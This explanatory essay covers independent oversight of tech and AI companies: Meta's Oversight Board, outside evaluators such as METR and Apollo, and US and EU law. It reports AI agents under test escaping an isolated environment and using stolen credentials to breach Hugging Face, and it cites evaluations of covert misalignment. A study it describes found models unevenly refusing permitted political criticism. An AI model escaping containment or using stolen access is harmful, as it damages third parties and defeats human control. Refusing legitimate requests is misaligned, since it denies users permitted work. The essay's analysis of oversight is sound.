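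Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can take the case to the Board, whether it concerns their own post or someone else's post that Meta refused to remove. Meta can also refer difficult cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* page lists three types of ruling. A standard decision reviews a case in depth and includes recommendations. A summary decision analyses a mistake that Meta admitted only after the Board had selected the case. An expedited decision deals with an urgent situation.

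All three types of decision bind Meta. Meta may reject the Board's recommendations, but it has to respond to them publicly. The same goes for policy advisory opinions, in which the Board gives its view on a broad question from Meta.

The binding part of a decision applies only to the post in question and, under the charter, to identical posts in a similar context where Meta can feasibly find them. The board's policy recommendations, which could help millions of other users, are advisory.

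### How context changes a post

One of the Board's first cases came from Brazil, where an Instagram user had posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms in October 2020 as part of an awareness campaign. Some showed uncovered nipples. The company's rules banned most nudity but allowed it for this purpose. An automated system removed the post anyway because it detected the nipples but missed the Portuguese words explaining the purpose of the photographs.

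Meta restored the post after the Board chose the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board still ruled against Meta and recommended that it improve its detection of words in images. Aswad and her co-chairs say that the Board's work on such posts pushed Meta to develop new ways of recognising health information.

An invented example shows why Meta might not have noticed the problem by itself. Suppose that software removes 100,000 nude images a day, of which 500 are about breast cancer and the rest break the rules. Then 99.5 percent of the removals are correct, which looks excellent. Suppose also that 2,000 of the removed images have medical words on them, including 450 of the 500 about breast cancer. If the software could pick out those 2,000, a person could correct most of the mistakes by checking only 2 percent of the removals.

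Context also matters for AI-generated video. Thubron's *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes* describes a fake video of damaged buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, posted by a user in the Philippines posing as a news source. The same video would have been harmless in a film. Several users reported it, but Meta didn't review it, and it carried no high-risk AI label until the Board intervened. The Board objected that Meta's labels often depend on users admitting they used AI, which someone posing as a news source is unlikely to do. The Board also asked for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content.

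Whether someone used AI to make a video is a poor guide to whether it should stay up. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board told Meta to remove a deepfake of a local British politician because it contained hate speech against refugees, so an AI label would not have been enough.

### How much the Board gets done

In 2023 the Board received 398,597 appeals and issued 53 decisions, according to Gadgetblog's *Meta’s Oversight Board made just 53 decisions in 2023*. That is about one decision for every 7,500 appeals. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Supreme Court Receives an Appeal Every 24 Seconds* reports that the Board received nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022. In 2024 it again issued 53 decisions: 32 standard, 19 summary and two expedited. Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it had issued more than 200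 decisions in total by July 2026.

The Board overturned Meta's original decision in about 90 percent of its 2023 cases. As with the Medicare reversal rates, this rate doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong overall, because the Board chooses which appeals to hear.

According to the Engadget report *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, rulings can also take months, by which time most of the people who will ever see a post have already seen it. The Board made a similar complaint about cross-check, a Meta programme that gave some high-profile users' posts an extra review before removal. Posts that broke the rules stayed up for days during that review, when they were spreading fastest.

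The Board's defence is that it picks cases that expose wider problems, which is a good reply if Meta then fixes them. Some of Meta's fixes reach far more people than any ruling. Meta now tells users which rule they have broken when it removes a post. Since early 2025, users who commit a first minor violation have been able to avoid a strike by completing an educational exercise.

It is harder to establish how often Meta follows the Board's advice. The table compares the Board's count from May 2024, a figure from Meta's report on the second half of 2024, and Yoshino and Lemos's figure.

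| Date | Recommendations | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 266 | Fully or partly implemented | 28% |
| May 2024 | 266 | Meta reported progress | 30% |
| End of 2024 | 292 | Meta had committed to them or was assessing whether they were feasible | 80% |
| July 2026 | More than 300 | Adopted in whole or in part, by the Board's count | About 75% |

The 80 percent includes ideas that Meta was only considering. The 75 percent could mean that Meta has finished a lot of work since 2024, or that the Board now counts more generously. Engadget describes it as the share of recommendations that led Meta to agree to at least some changes. In any such percentage, a clearer error message counts as much as an overhaul of the strike system.

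### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme and relax rules that protected immigrants and LGBT people. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that he consulted only a handful of people at Meta. He did not consult the Board, and one of its co-chairs said the changes came as a surprise.

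Meta was not required to consult the Board before changing its policies. It is required only to obey the Board's rulings on posts and respond to its recommendations. But the policy changes probably affected more posts than all the Board's rulings combined.

In February, a coalition of more than 250 organisations and advocates urged the Board's members to resign together. They argued that the Board had no real power and that its existence helped conceal this. Others have made similar calls for nearly as long as the Board has existed. Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020) asked the Board's American members to resign unless they got the power to act against voter suppression and climate denial.

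The co-chairs replied that they were investigating how the new policies affected pending cases, and would issue binding decisions and recommendations that Meta had to answer. The Board later ruled on 11 user appeals, which MLex's *Meta’s policy changes reflected in new user appeal cases, Oversight Board says* describes as its first decisions to reflect the changes. Meta also asked the Board for an advisory opinion on expanding Community Notes, the user-written comments that replaced fact-checkers, to more countries. Meta had already chosen Community Notes by then, so the Board could advise on the expansion but was too late to advise on the main decision.

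The Board can also make public statements without waiting for an appeal, and Meta can ignore these statements but cannot prevent them. In October 2026, the Board criticised Meta's treatment of political accounts in the United States and Brazil and called for more transparent and consistent enforcement around elections, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026).

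### Who controls the Board's future

An irrevocable trust protects money Meta has already paid but does not guarantee future payments. In the spring of 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering whether to stop supporting the Board. A month later, Meta committed a further $13 million, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, which cites Reuters. Carozza, a co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the money would secure the Board's operations through 2028 and that Meta had again promised to refer cases and respond to recommendations.

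Meta could respond to unwelcome rulings by letting the Board's funding run out. No evidence shows that members have softened a decision for this reason, and they have continued to overrule the company. Still, members who hope for renewal in 2028 have some reason to avoid a serious quarrel with Meta in 2027.

Other clients would make the Board less dependent on Meta. The Board has taken steps towards working with other companies, but Meta has so far declined to move the process forward, according to AInauten's summary of the Engadget report. An unnamed source told Engadget that some AI companies had privately expressed interest. None had done so publicly by July 2026.

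### The boards that collapsed at Google and Axon

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, describes two other companies' ethics boards, which failed much faster.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and shut it down about a week later, before it had given any advice. The shutdown followed a dispute over the council's membership, in which many employees objected to the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration.

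Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, had an ethics board for three years. In June 2022 it announced plans for drones armed with Tasers in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned.

Google's council lost its credibility before it started because of the members Google chose. The members of Axon's board had credibility but could not make the company consult them. Meta's Board has so far avoided Google's problem, partly because it has a say in choosing its own members. But in January 2025, like Axon's board, it could not make the company consult it.

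The mass resignation at Axon may have helped to stop a dangerous product, since the company put the drones on hold amid the outcry. But the advisory council that Axon created later that year comments on only a limited number of products. If Meta's board members had resigned, users would have lost the only outsiders who can order Meta to restore a post, and Meta might have replaced them with something weaker or with nothing. Staying seems defensible on balance, though the Board's muted first response to the January changes made it look more compliant than necessary.

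### Design choices for an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues break the design of a board into five choices. The table applies them to Meta's.

| Choice | Options | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret ethical principles, receive reports from whistleblowers | Mostly interprets Meta's rules, using international human rights law |
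| Legal structure | Part of the company, or a separate body under contract | Separate, with money from a trust |
| Members | Which people, with what expertise | Experts from several countries and professions |
| Decisions | Advisory or binding | Binding on posts, advisory on policy |
| Resources | Money, time, staff and information | Funding through 2028, and answers from Meta about its cases |

The choices depend on one another. Someone who oversees the release of an AI model needs technical expertise and the power to delay the release, whereas a contact point for whistleblowers mainly needs employees' trust. Schuett and colleagues consider releases one of the most important points at which to intervene. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw before a release can still stop it.

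They also warn that a board can make a company less careful if other teams assume that it will catch whatever they miss. This is Green's objection to human reviewers applied to a whole organisation. They suggest telling those teams plainly what the board does not check. That would help, although a release team under pressure may ignore it.

### What Board members propose for AI companies

In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos argued that AI companies should set up independent boards without waiting for a disaster. They want legislation too, but consider it too slow to keep up with the technology. In their view, effective oversight has three components:

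- Overseers who are independent and representative. They can make binding decisions, control their own membership and don't have to fear for their funding.
- Standards that the company cannot change for convenience. These could be commitments it has made in advance, or an outside source such as human rights law.
- Transparency about what the board decides, how it decides, and how the company responds.

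Yoshino and Lemos say that, at a minimum, a board should have irrevocable funding and a global membership. Its members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The board should publish its reasons, have a defined remit and a duty to act, and separate binding decisions from advice. The company should have to respond publicly to both. Yoshino and Lemos credit Anthropic with going further than many of its peers, for example through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but criticise the trust's secrecy.

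Most of this is sensible, but the January 2025 episode suggests that the list is incomplete. Meta's Board already had money in an irrevocable trust, international members, published reasons and binding rulings, and Meta still bypassed it. The list should also require companies to consult their boards before changing an important policy or releasing a product. A notice period of, say, 30 days would have given Meta's Board time to object publicly and also helped Axon's board. Companies could reasonably ask for an exception in emergencies, with an explanation afterwards.

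Another member, Nossel (2026), drew on her experience of the Board in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to assess what oversight of frontier AI would need. Her title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. That is a demanding standard, and a company that decides every few years whether to keep paying for its board is only weakly bound. Yoshino and Lemos also cite her complaint that Anthropic's published constitution for Claude has no means of enforcement and doesn't recognise the rights of Claude's users.

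On 1 October the whole Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter's main conditions are that a board must have diverse members, not work in isolation, and be independent of the companies it oversees. An essay in Just Security similarly favours several bodies over one, including oversight boards, campaign groups, academic laboratories and councils of users.

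The Board members' proposals are partly an advertisement for their own services, because new clients would bring money, credibility and a future that doesn't depend on Meta. That is a reason to check their claims about the Board's record against other sources. The proposals themselves can still be judged on their merits, and an AI company could adopt every item on Yoshino and Lemos's list without hiring anyone from the Board.

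### Whether case-by-case review suits AI systems

Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation differs from AI governance, but think the problem of constraining private power is the same in both. The differences seem larger than they acknowledge.

A disputed post is fixed and visible to other people, and Meta can carry out a ruling by restoring or deleting it. A chatbot's answer is usually private. A user who receives a slightly slanted answer has no reason to appeal, and the next user may get a different answer to the same question. The developer cannot correct one answer in isolation either, because changing the model or its instructions also changes its answers to other people.

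Some disputes at AI companies do resemble the Board's cases. When a developer bans a customer, it makes an identifiable decision about one person, who can object, and the developer can reverse the ban. In June 2026, the Board issued its first ruling on a similar kind of decision, the permanent disabling of accounts. According to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026), the Board called for clear information and a fair appeals process.

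The Board has had to use a different method for problems in the model itself. In July 2026 it published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, its first evaluation of large language models. The researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI seven questions, including requests for flyers and poems that criticised particular governments and leaders. They sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of requests about places with restrictive ones.

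PBS News' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against President Trump or King Charles, but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader. A board that heard only the Thai case might have accepted Claude's explanation that such material could put people at risk. The comparison makes that explanation less convincing, since some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders and then criticised other leaders.

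The study used few prompts and could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, deliberate restrictions or something else. It also found no significant difference in how often models refused to give opinions about the two kinds of government. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the Board has no formal way to influence the companies whose models it tested.

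Meta's own moderation now raises the same problem. In March 2026 the company announced that it would rely more on advanced AI models. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages, but asked for regular audits and published test results. The Board has had early, confidential access to the system, and in October it began a study of how companies should use such models, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

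Omni's *Intern kritik på Meta mot allt mer AI-moderering* reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the software misses nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removes posts. Meta answered that its AI systems make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers. Both claims could be true. For example, if reviewers made 700 errors in English and 300 in other languages, and the software made 450 and 420, total errors would fall by 13 percent while errors in other languages rose by 40 percent. An audit that counted errors separately for each language would reveal such a rise, which the board could not detect from 53 rulings a year.

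Case review is still useful alongside such audits, because a single appeal can alert auditors to a problem they had not thought to measure, as the Brazilian user's did. It is least suited to deciding whether a company should release a new model. Meta can restore a post months later, but once a developer releases a model for public download, no board can recall the copies. A board with power over releases would have to decide beforehand, using evidence about the whole system, and would need skilled testers with access to the model to produce that evidence.

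## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

A few organisations already do the kind of testing that a board with power over releases would need. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. It works inside frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, and those firms decide what it may see.

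In these evaluations, a false negative is a dangerous model that passes its tests, and a false positive is a safe model that fails them. An insurer knows which patient it has refused. But if a company releases a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients may never have used the company's products, and they have no decision to appeal.

### The argument from independence

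One can argue, without assuming anyone is dishonest, that a company that profits from releasing a model should not be the only judge of that model's safety.

Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion and bring everyone, developer included, benefits worth $4 billion. If the model is dangerous, it will do $100 billion of damage, including $10 billion to the developer from lawsuits and lost customers. The developer expects to gain as long as the probability of danger is below 20 percent, but everyone taken together gains only if it is below 4 percent. If the probability is between 4 and 20 percent, even an honest and well-informed developer has a financial reason to release a model that is expected to do more harm than good.

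The developer also estimates the probability of harm. Staff who have spent a year on a model and own shares in the company may accept weak evidence that it is safe. An outside evaluator can correct the estimate, but if the evaluator accurately reports a 10 percent probability, the developer still has the same reason to release the model. Changing that incentive requires either giving someone else the power to stop the release or making the developer pay for more of the damage.

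Outside evaluators have biases too. One who would share the blame for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product may want to hold back too many models. That is a good reason not to give one evaluator the final decision, but it doesn't make the developer's own tests more trustworthy.

### What the companies' own boards can do

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later opened a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board, and Microsoft invested billions without a direct say in governance, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* explains. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive.

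On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares in the company at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not enforce the decision once the staff refused to accept it. They had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

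In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they permitted the change. *Update* (2026), by the campaign Not For Private Gain, describes one concession as the most important: directors must consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release, which no outside evaluator can do. However, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, and the committee can act only on dangers it hears about.

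Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect up to a majority of the board. They cannot stop a release themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to overrule management, or replace the directors, and a company may decide on a release before they can do either. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This lets the company fix a badly designed trust, but the trustees keep their power only as long as enough shareholders tolerate it.

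### Testing on the companies' terms

METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of other companies' models, beginning with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Those first evaluators worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to publish their findings. They could not retrain GPT-4 to bring out hidden abilities, and OpenAI released a later version than the ones they had tested. The work was a trial of what an audit might involve, and nobody had promised that the results would affect the release.

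In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The companies did not pay the institute's staff, but the agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to delay a release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as protection against the company's own blind spots. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing regardless of their conclusions, and reviews their drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information.

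METR negotiated better terms for a pilot in February and March 2026, which it describes in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. None of the four could veto the public report. But METR says frankly that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability":

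- A company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left.
- A company could redact any of its private information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
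- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR says it needs good working relationships with the companies. It does not accept payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore afford to offend a company, but that company could then deny it further access.

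Working with AI companies has not stopped METR from criticising them. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. This criticism is a good sign of METR's independence, though METR could not make Anthropic act on it.

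### The Hugging Face incident and the September pledges

Demand for outside evaluators rose sharply after July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

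OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site, over three visits. They had access to more material than they had time to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

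On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. Altman made a similar pledge the same day and spoke of "employee-like access".

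Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. Giving auditors more access to staff can make such friendships more likely. A company could reduce this risk by rotating the evaluators, but it would lose what each team had learned.

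The pledges left open who would control publication. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

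### What the companies had signed by late November

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms in the table come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and from thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model does what its developer intends.

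| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six staff with company hardware, offices and internal systems | METR decides. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
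| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with approved employees | Two reports, with redactions and a restriction on what employees say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training | Model versions and records from that run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
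| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, documents and researchers for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared it to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the agreement sound stronger than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

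Anthropic also does not share information with METR about model architecture, the basic design of its models. Architecture is a trade secret worth protecting, but some designs make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, so the withheld information could matter a great deal to safety. A Financial Express column suggests that an independent security expert should decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. Such an expert could also examine the designs that evaluators are not allowed to see.

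OpenAI's agreements are narrower. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

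Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo may only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing false rumours, but readers won't know whether the omitted claim was a rumour or a serious failure. An employee who is not on the approved list has a further reason to keep quiet, because if she contacts Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her.

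### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. Two of them linked their dismissal to contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

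OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company says its investigation found more than the researchers admit in their public letter. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that OpenAI suspected them of leaking secret model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with that person. The researchers deny breaking any rules and say they never received a written explanation.

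Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining staff now know that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to outsiders, and they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. OpenAI could reduce the damage by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators. Anthropic has done something similar by telling employees to share information with METR except in listed categories.

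### What the law adds

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

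Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not specify who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is accurate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and nothing in the accord would let anyone contradict that claim.

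American states began with disclosure requirements. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. By June 2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough, and he called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicts that critics will accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. That worry is fair given the cost of compliance, but Anthropic is also taking a risk by asking for a regulator with power over its own releases.

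Two California bills concern the evaluators themselves. The 2025 text of SB 813 would let the state license private bodies to certify AI models. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct, but other laws would determine who needs an audit.

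The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it.

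| Route | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | None | Only the company |
| SB 813 (2025 text) | The developer, from licensed bodies | The developer, as a client | Whatever the certifier requires | Only the developer, though a certifier can refuse its certificate |
| AB 1405 (2025 text) | The audited company, from enrolled auditors | Normally the audited company | None | Only the company |
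| EU AI Act | The Commission, for its own evaluations | Presumably the Commission | The model and, if necessary, its source code | The Commission, once the model is on the market |

Even the Commission does not approve models in advance. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that two models were involved, one of them unreleased. A regulator with power only over releases could not have prevented the attack. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to notice such a danger because they can examine models while the company is still developing and using them internally, but they have no power to stop the work.

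### The credit-rating objection

The strongest criticism of outside evaluation draws on an example from finance. Before the 2008 crash, banks packaged loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to certify the packages as safe. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a bank denied the top rating could go to a more lenient agency, so strict agencies lost business. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl expects AI auditors to behave the same way if developers choose and pay them.

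Letting a developer choose which evaluation to publish would be a problem even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose each of five evaluators has an 80 percent chance of recognising a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer has to accept the verdict of one evaluator chosen at random, the model passes 20 percent of the time. If the developer can approach all five and publish the most favourable result, the model passes 67 percent of the time.

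The objection does not fit METR well, because METR takes no payment. But METR still depends on companies for access, and its own account of the 2026 pilot shows that this influenced what it left out. The objection applies much better to Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for evaluations led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Paying Accenture is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own conditions, which, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, rule out evaluators that own its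 shares or receive its funding.

#### Licensing

A state could license evaluators and revoke the licences of those that are too lenient. Scholl objects that rating agencies had government certification too. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that the accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. The threat of losing a licence would be even weaker in AI, because a regulator that banned one of the few competent evaluators might be unable to replace it. Licensing could still exclude firms with obvious conflicts of interest, and a register like the one in AB 1405 would help people find out about past misconduct.

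#### Pooled funding

Developers could pay into a common fund, which would then assign the evaluators. A similar arrangement made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make evaluators improve their methods. That loss seems acceptable, since the competition he describes rewards speed and low cost, and the fund could pay for research into better methods separately. Specialisation is a more practical difficulty, because a lottery between METR and SecureBio would often send the wrong experts. The fund would have to select evaluators by expertise before assigning them at random.

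Pooled funding would not have helped METR in the 2026 pilot, because its problem was access. Only a law can require a company to give evaluators access. New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that the law would also need a regulator that looks for violations without waiting for complaints.

#### Liability

The third reply is to make developers pay for more of the damage they cause. In the example at the start of the section, a developer that expected to pay $50 billion of the $100 billion would gain from a release only if the probability of danger were below 4 percent, the same threshold as for everyone combined. It would then want an evaluator that finds problems. SB 813's 2025 text worked against this incentive by giving certified developers a defence in court. If a certificate cut the developer's expected payment from $10 billion to $4 billion, the developer would gain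 from a release as long as the probability of danger were below 50 percent, and a lenient certifier would be very valuable to it.

California is now testing how much liability existing law provides. Its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but the court might count many more violations.

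The state is also asking the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order could do more than the penalties, because OpenAI would have to obey it whether or not it had agreed to outside scrutiny. But the lawsuit came four months after the attack, and no company could pay for the worst accidents its critics fear. Liability gives developers a reason to want honest evaluations beforehand, but it works best for harms they can pay for.
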